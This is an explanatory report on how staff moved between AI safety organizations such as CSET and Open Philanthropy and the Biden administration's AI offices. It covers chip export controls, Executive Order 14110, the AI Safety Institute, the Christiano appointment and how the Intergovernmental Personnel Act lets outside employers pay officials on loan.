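# Personnel ties between the Biden administration's AI offices and AI safety organizations

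## Which government offices and outside organizations are involved?

President Joe Biden's administration (January 2021 to January 2025) made federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in a few White House offices and the Commerce Department. Some of the officials involved came from AI safety organizations, which are nonprofits, think tank programs and funders that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some later took jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were in effect steering Biden's policy from inside the government. Ben Buchanan, one of the White House advisers at issue, replied in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) that he had followed every ethics rule and answered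 only to the president and the senior White House staff.

### The White House and Commerce offices

The National Security Council (NSC) staff coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. Within two weeks of Biden's inauguration, his NSC had a directorate for technology and national security, with Tarun Chhabra as its senior director. Axios' *Biden's whole-of-National Security Council strategy* (2021) listed it among the teams working on China. Chhabra's portfolio included AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum computing, export controls and limits on investment, according to the Aspen Security Forum's short biography, *Tarun Chhabra*. NSC staff do not issue regulations themselves, but work to get the departments to agree on them. For the chip controls, those departments were Commerce, Defense, Energy and State.

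Commerce then issued the controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees export control policy. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted China's ability to buy and make high-end chips (BIS, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Under the rule, BIS would presume against granting licenses for sales to China. The rule also relied on a provision that extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American inputs or know-how, so foreign factories could not simply replace the American supply. The fullest account of how the controls came about is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

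BIS tightened the controls in October 2023, after the chipmaker Nvidia designed modified chips for the Chinese market, and again in December 2024. In its last days, the administration added the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide framework for AI chip sales. The White House and Commerce sometimes disagreed. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, Commerce proposed in 2023 letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one of the modified models, but the White House and the other three departments refused.

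The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, also employed people who worked on the chip controls. Its best-known AI document, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), came out three days before those controls and dealt with quite different harms, such as wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error. It set out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint was not binding, but it invited policymakers to write it into law. Biden's AI officials were not all in one camp. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint, accused the AI safety network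 of peddling "speculative science fiction."

The National Economic Council (NEC), the president's economic policy staff, dealt with electricity, permits and data centers for AI. In September 2024 the White House (2024) put the NEC, the NSC and the deputy chief of staff's office jointly in charge of a task force on AI data centers, after a meeting that included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. A month later, in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) asked the NEC's director to coordinate an assessment of the American AI industry's competitive position within 180 days, a deadline that fell three months after Biden left office.

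Commerce's other AI office, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), was new. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it the same week as Biden's main AI order and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly director in February 2024. In April she added five more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

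AISI's job was to develop standards and test advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Testing was voluntary for AI labs. According to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), by late October 2024 the institute had testing agreements with two leading developers, and the department had completed a pre-release test of one new model.

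In June 2025, Raimondo's successor announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its list of example risks omitted "system autonomy", which Biden's memorandum had included, and evaluating adversaries' AI systems became a named duty.

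### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists eight principles, beginning with safety and security. The others concern innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. The order's strictest provision used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, to make companies report to Commerce. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). Developers had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Owners of very large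 computing clusters had to report those too. The order did not require anyone to get a license. It also called for an "AI talent surge", with faster routes for hiring specialists into agencies, and created a White House AI Council of 28 named officials under the deputy chief of staff for policy. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it with 77 other revoked Biden actions, most of them unrelated to technology. A second Trump order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under 14110. The revocation did not end the chip controls, which rested on separate export law.

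### The outside organizations

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members prioritize reducing catastrophic risks from AI. It has no membership roll, so unless an official has said they are an effective altruist, calling them one is a looser claim than naming a job or a grant.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker closely aligned with the movement, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and said it had given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving 2025).

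Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019 under Jason Matheny, who later worked in Biden's White House. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million before the launch and another $42 million in 2021, nearly all of its funding at the time. CSET's researchers wrote about the chip supply chain, among other topics. Its spokesperson said that the center alone chose its projects and recommendations.

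RAND is a far older think tank, best known for defense research. Matheny has run it since leaving the White House in 2022. In April and May 2023, Open Philanthropy granted RAND $15.5 million for work on AI risks and biosecurity, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places technology specialists in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks and pays their salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that the program pursues no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk.

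The two most relevant frontier labs are OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. It received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and Microsoft later became its main corporate partner, having invested $13 billion by October 2023. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Moskovitz took part in its first large investment round that year, and by late 2023 Amazon and Google were preparing to invest billions.

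### Timeline

The dispute over personnel continued after Biden's term. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Trump administration pushed out CAISI director Collin Burns after four days in 2026 because of Burns's ties to Anthropic. By then the company was in open conflict with the Pentagon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | CSET opens at Georgetown with Open Philanthropy's money. |
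| Early 2021 | Biden takes office and CSET researchers begin to join the NSC and OSTP staffs. Moskovitz invests in Anthropic. |
| 2022 | Horizon starts its fellowship program. |
| October 2022 | OSTP publishes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on October 4. BIS issues the first chip controls on October 7. |
| October to November 2023 | Politico reports on Open Philanthropy's funding of fellows. Biden signs Executive Order 14110, and Commerce announces AISI in the same week. |
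| 2024 | Raimondo names AISI's leaders. Cruz writes to agencies about outside AI fellows. |
| October 24, 2024 | Biden makes AISI the government's main contact for voluntary model testing. |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| June 3, 2025 | Commerce announces that AISI will become CAISI. |
| November 18, 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. |
| February to April 2026 | The Pentagon effectively blacklists Anthropic after the company refuses to loosen safeguards on weapons and surveillance uses. Burns loses the CAISI post. The Washington Examiner publishes documents on Buchanan's pay. |

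### Five kinds of tie

The Washington Examiner article shows how easily separate facts can be conflated, partly because they involve different kinds of links. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and he and Tuna fund Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET. Buchanan worked at CSET, then moved to the White House and helped design chip controls, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Evidence supports each of these statements, but the article itself concedes that together they do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

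An official's earlier job can show where they learned the subject and whom they knew. Buchanan, Chhabra and their colleague Saif Khan had co-written CSET reports in favor of tighter chip controls before they joined the administration, so they clearly brought those ideas with them. But an earlier job doesn't show that the former employer still had influence over them. It also doesn't show whether the hires led to the policy, since a president who already wanted chip controls would look for people who had studied them. Former officials told The Wire China that instructions to start on controls for chipmaking equipment came as early as the transition.

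Outside pay during government service is more serious because the official then has a second employer while doing public work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a person take a temporary federal post while staying on the payroll of a university or nonprofit. In Buchanan's case, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Horizon used Open Philanthropy's grant to cover its first fellows. An outside group paid in both cases, but taxpayers ultimately bore the cost in Buchanan's. Payroll records would not show whether either outside employer gave instructions.

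A job taken after leaving government, such as Chhabra's current post as Anthropic's head of national security policy, shows that the new employer valued the official's knowledge, contacts or views. On its own, it is not evidence about the official's decisions in office. Assessing those would require knowing when the two sides first discussed the job and what the official was deciding at the time. It also helps to know where other officials went. Pirate Wires looked up 35 former Biden staffers who had some involvement in AI policy and found that most of the top ones had gone to universities and think tanks, with some in the AI industry.

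A grant to an employer links the funder to individual employees only indirectly. CSET received $97 million from a single source, which is a fair reason to ask what that source hoped for and to read CSET's recommendations with that question in mind. Still, a researcher there may never have dealt with the funder, and donors often choose groups that already agree with them. A grant also doesn't give the funder an ownership stake. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Politico that the $30 million for OpenAI supported safety work and was not an equity investment.

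Investments and board seats need to be checked separately, because an investor has a financial reason to want a company to prosper, while a board member can have a say in how it is run without having any money in it. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board in 2023 and, by Open Philanthropy's account, had no financial interest in the company. Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, in September 2023, more than a year after leaving the White House. RAND described him as a financially disinterested trustee. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic did not give a former CSET researcher on the NSC staff a financial interest in the company. Anyone who argues that the stake swayed such a person needs evidence of the steps in between, such as a condition on a grant or a request from the funder.

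## Who entered Biden's AI offices from AI labs, think tanks and safety groups?

Of the seven main people who made this move, five had been at CSET and two had worked for frontier labs. Only Paul Christiano came from a nonprofit devoted entirely to the safety of advanced AI. Three of the seven had served in government before, so they were not really outsiders.

| Official | Work before joining | Earlier government service | Posts under Biden |
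|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET (founding director) | Director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm | NSC and OSTP, March 2021 to June 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET and Brookings | NSC staff; Pentagon speechwriter | NSC, 2021 to 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown and CSET | None listed | NSC; White House special adviser for AI from June 2023 |
| Saif Khan | CSET; earlier a technology lawyer | None listed | NSC; adviser to the commerce secretary |
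| Jeff Alstott | IARPA | IARPA program manager | NSC and OSTP; at RAND by April 2023 |
| Tantum Collins | Google DeepMind; CSET fellow | None listed | OSTP, 2021 to 2022; NSC from late 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI | None listed | AISI, from April 2024 |

"None listed" means that the official's published biographies mention no government job before 2021.

### The CSET group

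Jason Matheny arrived with the highest rank. In March 2021, according to FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, he became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for the same subjects at the NSC, and deputy director for national security at OSTP. He therefore held posts in two offices that work differently. In Wiblin and Harris's *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (2023), a podcast episode recorded between Collins's two White House jobs, Collins said that OSTP had traditionally done more of the long-range planning, while the NSC was closer to senior leaders' decisions and had less time to look ahead.

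Jason Matheny's two years at CSET came between government jobs. According to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he directed IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for the American intelligence agencies. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised on AI and defense. He also co-led the Obama White House's 2016 plan for AI research and sat on a White House AI committee created in 2018, under Trump, according to an early CSET staff page copied in LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*.

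The commission may have helped Matheny get a White House job as much as CSET did. It had issued its recommendations only weeks earlier, and FedScoop noted that he would help oversee some of the changes he had recommended. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already tweeted about American leadership in AI after the commission briefed him.

Matheny also had an affinity with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy explained its first grant to CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, writing that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. It also valued his national security record and had checked his reputation with people in defense and intelligence. A president who wanted an experienced intelligence official could have picked Matheny for different reasons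 from those of a donor worried about AI.

Tarun Chhabra was already running the NSC's technology directorate when Matheny arrived, so Matheny didn't bring him in. Brookings listed Chhabra among its experts joining the administration and said he had been a fellow there, later a nonresident one, from 2017 until 2021. He was also a senior fellow at CSET. His Aspen Security Forum biography lists earlier jobs as the NSC's director of strategic planning and as speechwriter to the secretary of defense. He could be traced to Brookings or the NSC as easily as to CSET, the tie critics cite. He later held the coordinator title that had been Matheny's.

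Ben Buchanan is a clearer example of someone moving from a think tank into a powerful AI post. He was an assistant teaching professor at Georgetown, researching cybersecurity and statecraft, when he joined CSET's founding team. He later directed CSET's CyberAI project, which studied what AI means for attacking and defending computer networks. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny, his former boss at CSET, hired him into the White House under an arrangement that kept him on Georgetown's payroll. This is the only documented case of one of the seven recruiting another.

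Buchanan stayed for all four years, first as a director for technology and national security on the NSC staff, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan*. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates his time as White House special adviser for AI from June 2023 to January 2025. His remit in that job was wider than any of the others'. He was responsible for coordinating the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

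Saif Khan joined the NSC as a director for technology and national security after studying semiconductors and AI at CSET. He has degrees in physics and law, and before CSET he worked as an intellectual property lawyer at technology companies, including Hewlett-Packard. For part of his time at the NSC, he was also a visiting professor at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research. *Saif Khan*, his biography at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also lists work advising the Republican-chaired House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Khan later became principal adviser and coordinator on AI policy to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department issued the chip controls and housed AISI.

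Ryan Fedasiuk, a former CSET analyst, advised the State Department on Chinese technology on a CSET fellowship, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. The table leaves him out because he was an adviser on one country's technology, not an official with broad responsibility for AI.

### What Open Philanthropy's money bought

Open Philanthropy's support for CSET totals $101.92 million, slightly more than the $97 million given in press accounts. The funder's records show $55 million in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, $38.92 million in August 2021. *CSET receives $42 million grant, set to self-fund through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, also put the total above $100 million.

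The dates of the grants matter more than the difference of a few million dollars, because almost all the money that supported CSET while Matheny and Chhabra worked there came from the original $55 million. The January 2021 grant came just as the administration was taking office, and the two had left for the White House before the August 2021 grant. The full $97 million therefore includes a large sum that the center received after they had gone.

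Open Philanthropy's grant page lists three main goals for CSET, including preparing staff, students, faculty and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community." Critics are right that the movement of CSET staff into government was intended, but the goal wasn't secret, at least in CSET's case, because the funder published it.

The same page gives less support to the idea that Open Philanthropy had a fixed regulatory program. It wrote in 2019 that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and it listed the chance of CSET provoking such regulation among the grant's risks. It also worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. It hoped the grant would make officials better informed. That is still a form of influence, since a donor who chooses which experts to support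 has a say in what "well-informed" means.

Open Philanthropy had also written that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny, the center's founder, left. He left in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy made the $38.92 million grant. His successor, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya that the first grant had been a gamble and that the new one validated the center's work and its early effects on policy.

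CSET was also less of an outsider than its funding suggests. Its founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former Pentagon cyber planner and a former chief judge of the military appeals court who had served on the NSC staff. Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Another founding member, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy's staff. CSET's first reports covered subjects such as military AI, robotics patents and training AI on small amounts of data. Collins, who had been affiliated with the center, singled out its work on the semiconductor supply chain and said few Washington think tanks had such expertise at the time. A job at CSET is therefore good evidence that someone studied technology and national security but weak evidence that they feared human extinction from AI.

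CSET was not the only think tank to lose staff to the Biden administration. The day after the inauguration, the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, congratulated nine of its experts and alumni and two board members on their new government posts (CNAS (2021)). They included Avril Haines, the new director of national intelligence, and Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy at the NSC. CNAS is an imperfect comparison because it also took Open Philanthropy grants for AI research. But its people spread across the foreign policy bureaucracy, as think tank staff usually do when the presidency changes hands. CSET's went mostly to one small team, and they came from a center with one dominant donor. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a separate $3 million for the CyberAI project, but only in March 2022, when Buchanan was already in the White House.

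### Jeff Alstott and Tantum Collins

Jeff Alstott fits this pattern least closely. Before serving in the White House as an NSC director and an assistant director of OSTP, he was a program manager at IARPA, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a conference biography. His portfolio there covered AI, biosecurity and forecasting, and he helped lead intelligence working groups on AI. He had also held academic posts and worked for the World Bank. While he was at the NSC, Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* still described him as a member of the intelligence community. Neither biography lists an AI safety organization before his White House service.

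Alstott is included in the network because Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* called him a well-known effective altruist, and because he went from government to RAND, where Matheny had become chief executive. He may well have shared the movement's concerns all along, but the government hired him from one of its own agencies, so a count of people entering from safety groups should leave him out.

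Tantum Collins came from a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, where he spent more than five years and led a team studying how research gets done. He was also a nonresident fellow at CSET. He joined OSTP in 2021 as an assistant director, overseeing AI and national security questions (GovAI's *Tantum Collins*). He stayed about a year and then planned to take an academic fellowship on AI and democracy, but colleagues persuaded him to return. By early 2024 he was handling AI at the NSC as a director for technology and national security, according to Penguin Random House's *Tantum Collins*.

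Collins is unusual among these officials in having talked at length about his views, which he did with Wiblin while between posts. Wiblin worked for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group close to effective altruism, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy was one of its largest donors. Despite the friendly setting, Collins spent part of the conversation criticizing the movement. He said that people who worry about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster) do excellent work, but at their worst they treat every other concern as negligible. He urged listeners to take seriously the researchers who study AI's present harms. He also said that White House staff did not rank problems the way Open Philanthropy did, and that officials were mostly fitting AI into older worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He noted that he was speaking as a private citizen with a limited view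 of the government, but his remarks suggest that a person's opinions can't be reliably inferred from their résumé.

He also said the government kept drawing on so few institutions because not many people combined technical knowledge of AI with an interest in policy, and in the United States people in the two professions live thousands of miles apart. Short tenures made this worse. White House staff typically stay for 12 to 24 months, and by the time Collins finished his first year, many of the people he had started with were gone. An office with that turnover is always hiring, and a think tank that has spent two years training AI specialists is well placed to fill the openings.

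### The Christiano appointment

The most contested hire was Paul Christiano, who joined the AI Safety Institute. He had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, which became standard across the industry. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on keeping future AI systems in line with human interests. A project he started to test frontier models independently of their developers became part of METR, a separate evaluation group.

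In March 2024, before Commerce announced anything, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if he got the job. They feared his association with effective altruism, and with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself. One source alleged that the department had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day.

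The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" but didn't say whether they worked at NIST. It also didn't name the employees who had threatened to quit or say how many there were. A month later, the technology site Ars Technica still described the staff opposition as "rumors," in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Some NIST scientists probably did object, but whether anyone seriously meant to quit remains unproven.

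The worry was reasonable, even if the scale of the protest is doubtful. NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and nobody had an established way to measure whether a general-purpose model might one day help cause a catastrophe. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work Biden's order had assigned, which included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also thought the fast hire deserved praise, given the order's deadlines. But he understood the scientists' apprehension about testing for hypothetical risks, and he said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it was going to drive out the agency's best people.

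In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had already complained to NIST that it was planning research grants connected with AISI without announcing a competition. RAND, which Matheny was running by then, was a possible recipient. Some people were bound to see further favoritism in an appointment that seemed to come from the top and went to someone linked to the same movement.

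Raimondo went ahead on April 16, 2024. In the announcement by NIST and Commerce, she said that the department needed the country's top talent and that the new leaders were "the best in their fields." Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, said the administration wanted experts from civil society and the technology industry as well as scientists. Neither addressed the complaint about effective altruism. The stronger argument for Christiano was his experience. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, concentrating on capabilities that matter for national security, and to advise on reducing the risks, and he had already built an organization to do much the same thing. Few candidates had that experience in 2024, and most of those who did would have come from the labs or the same small group of nonprofits.

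Press coverage focused on his pessimism. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI doomer" in its headline because he had once estimated a 50 percent chance that AI development would end in doom. Ars Technica reported a fear that NIST was encouraging speculation instead of science. A tester who expects disaster could choose alarming tests or read too much into the results. The remedy is to publish the methods so that others can repeat the tests. Excluding everyone with a strong view on the danger would have ruled out many of the people who knew how to look for it.

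Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a different case in a July 1, 2024 letter to Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that some officials carrying out Biden's order were "closely tied" to the companies that already dominated the industry, and that they might be receiving other companies' confidential data. A footnote named Christiano, because he used to run a team at OpenAI, and Collins, because he had spent five years at DeepMind.

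Cruz's concern is valid in principle, since a company handing over an unreleased model has reason to care if the examiner once worked for a rival. But the footnote cites only past employment for both men, with no evidence that either still had shares in, pay from or any obligation to his old company. It also omits Christiano's years at the Alignment Research Center. Elsewhere in the letter, Cruz attacked effective altruism over Dustin Moskovitz's funding of fellows in federal agencies, but he did not connect Christiano with that money.

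The two criticisms are in some tension. The reported objectors at NIST feared that Christiano would exaggerate the dangers of AI, while Cruz feared that people like him would serve the companies building it. Both fears could be justified if alarm about AI led to rules that only large companies could afford to follow, and Cruz did say that Biden's order protected established firms. But Christiano's employment history isn't evidence of whether regulation would have that effect.

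### How much of the staff were they?

Raimondo named seven AISI leaders in February and April 2024, and only Christiano came from a frontier lab or an organization focused on catastrophic AI risk. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer who had worked in the Obama White House, at a financial technology start-up and on Biden's transition team. She then joined the National Economic Council, where she was "a driving force" behind the domestic provisions of Biden's AI order on competition, privacy, workers and consumers, according to NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024). Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, was a NIST scientist who had led work on the agency's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

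The other four had equally varied careers. Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, had managed staff at another Commerce agency. Rob Reich, a senior adviser, was a Stanford political scientist and philosopher. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was an anthropologist who had run research programs for the Pentagon and IARPA. Mark Latonero, who handled international work, came from OSTP and had earlier advised the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies founded to discuss responsible uses of AI. His advisory role there could be called an industry tie, though to a different set of organizations.

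The most senior people in the White House had no such background either. Reed, who had been Biden's chief of staff during the vice presidency, chaired the council that oversaw the AI order. Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP from 2022, was a former head of NIST. Matheny and Chhabra were deputy assistants to the president, a senior rank but one step below the assistants to the president, such as Sullivan, who ran the main policy staffs.

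Within OSTP, the network's people were concentrated in one part of the office. Collins described three teams that worked on AI: a small group dedicated to it, the national security team, where he worked, and the science and society team, which produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Alondra Nelson, who led the Blueprint, is a sociologist, and her co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian became one of the network's harshest public critics. Another OSTP adviser, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, led the 2023 update of the national AI research plan. Her previous job was at the National Security Commission on AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*.

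That commission was also a source of staff. Seth Center, who had led the writing of its final report, became the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology (Sunnylands' *Dr. Seth Center*). Matheny, deBlanc-Knowles and Center all had ties to the commission, while Matheny, Alstott and Russell all had ties to IARPA. The CSET group deserves the extra attention because it is larger than either of these and has a single donor behind it. But Matheny belongs to all three groups, and the field is so small that almost any institution will look like a hub if you start tracing ties from it.

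The CSET link was strongest on the NSC's technology staff. Buchanan, Khan, Alstott and Collins each served there as director for technology and national security at some point, and Matheny and Chhabra held the posts above them. Five of those six had a CSET affiliation, a striking concentration in the office that coordinated policy on chips and AI. That proportion doesn't apply to the whole staff, because these six were identified by people looking for ties, and colleagues without any would have attracted less notice.

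The only available government-wide count is rough. The White House said in April 2024 that agencies had hired 150 people into AI roles since Biden's order. Seven people would be less than 5 percent of that number, but most of the seven joined before the order and so aren't included in it. The figure also doesn't show the hires' rank or how many fellows outside groups were paying. Cruz asked Raimondo for the missing information about Commerce: the name, office, duties and hiring program of every person on loan to the department, and the number of employees it had hired for AI work since October 2023. His staff had already asked once without a reply, and he gave her until July 15.

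## How can an outside organization pay someone who works in a federal agency?

The usual legal route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which let Buchanan work in the White House while Georgetown kept him on its payroll. Federal law normally makes it a crime for federal employees to accept a salary for their government work from anyone but the government, but the IPA makes an exception for people on loan from another employer.

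### How an assignment works

Only certain employers can lend people to the government. U.S. Code's *Title 5* lists state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centers and, since 1978, nonprofits that advise, research or teach for governments as one of their main functions. Ordinary companies are not on the list. Before an agency certifies a nonprofit, the nonprofit must submit its articles of incorporation, bylaws and proof of its tax status, under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. The certification is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency.

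The person must have worked for the employer for at least 90 days in a career position, so a donor can't have a nonprofit hire someone and send them to an agency right away. The agency has to decide that the work will benefit both it and the employer. Then the agency, the employer and the employee sign an agreement covering the employee's duties, supervision, pay and ethics obligations. OPM advises that the agreement also guarantee the employee's return to their old job or a comparable one.

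An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. After four years in a row, the person must return to the employer for at least 12 months before taking another. Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the outside employer. The employer therefore has some leverage, even if it has no part in the daily work.

The statute leaves supervision to the agreement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 53 agreements from the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration. Everyone in the sample had a supervisor, according to GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). OPM's current guidance lets borrowed staff lead projects and assign work to federal employees, but not rate, discipline or reward anyone.

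Who pays depends on the type of assignment. Almost everyone comes "on detail", which means they remain an employee of the outside organization, and the agency can repay all, some or none of the cost. If the agency instead gives the person a temporary federal appointment, it pays them directly. OPM says that whichever side benefits more should pay more of the cost, but in GAO's sample the agencies usually repaid all or most of the salary and benefits. NASA tried to make employers cover at least 10 percent but gave up in 2010 because most of the universities it worked with had no money for it.

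The ban on outside salaries still applies to people on detail, but the lending employer may pay them without reimbursement from the agency. Robert Cusick (2006), then director of the Office of Government Ethics, explained in a memo, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, that Congress had specifically allowed this and that Justice Department lawyers had advised informally that the general ban could not cancel that permission. Their reasoning covers only pay from the lending employer, so it would not protect a donor who paid the official directly.

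Most other federal ethics laws apply too. Without a waiver, someone on detail may not take official action that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. A professor on loan from Georgetown, for example, could not choose Georgetown for a federal contract. People on detail also may not represent their outside employer before the government, and some restrictions continue after they leave. But the conflict-of-interest law does not automatically cover the interests of the employer's donors, and critics of the AI network worry about those interests.

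Public disclosure also has a gap. Someone on detail must file a public financial report if they fill an established post that requires one, but generally not if they have a set of ad hoc duties. In that case, the agency may still require a confidential report.

### The missing records

No one in the government knows how many people work under the IPA at any one time, because each agency keeps its own agreements and has not had to send copies to OPM since 1997. Counting was easier when agencies had to send copies, and GAO's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* (1989) reported 3,996 agreements by 36 agencies over five years in the 1980s.

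In 2022, GAO compared OPM's database with the agencies' own figures. The Energy Department reported 53 people who had come in from outside between October 2015 and June 2019, but the database listed only one. The department had not broken any rule, because OPM required agencies to report people on appointments but not people on detail.

GAO recommended that OPM start collecting the numbers. OPM refused, arguing that new reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the program, and that agencies already kept accurate records. GAO answered that the agencies in its review, except for parts of the Defense Department, had produced their figures promptly when asked, so a regular request need not burden them much.

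Each agency GAO examined took in fewer than 100 people a year through the program, less than 1 percent of its civilian workforce. But GAO did not examine the White House, where a few people can have a lot of influence, and its figures don't identify the lending organizations' donors.

### Buchanan's salary and a Horizon fellow's

The Washington Examiner obtained the records of Buchanan's assignment through a Freedom of Information Act request. They show that the government reimbursed Georgetown each month for his pay, so taxpayers bore the cost of his work in the White House. If Georgetown paid him $10,000 for a month's work out of a grant to CSET, for example, the government's reimbursement would restore that $10,000 to the grant. Moskovitz therefore did not pay Buchanan's White House salary, even though his philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money.

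The arrangement still left Buchanan with a job to return to, since he called his White House service a leave from his professorship. He also got the post through Matheny, his former boss. GAO found that agencies mostly filled IPA assignments this way, through existing partnerships and professional contacts instead of advertising. The program's speed is one of its attractions, but it also makes it easy for a small group to keep hiring its own members.

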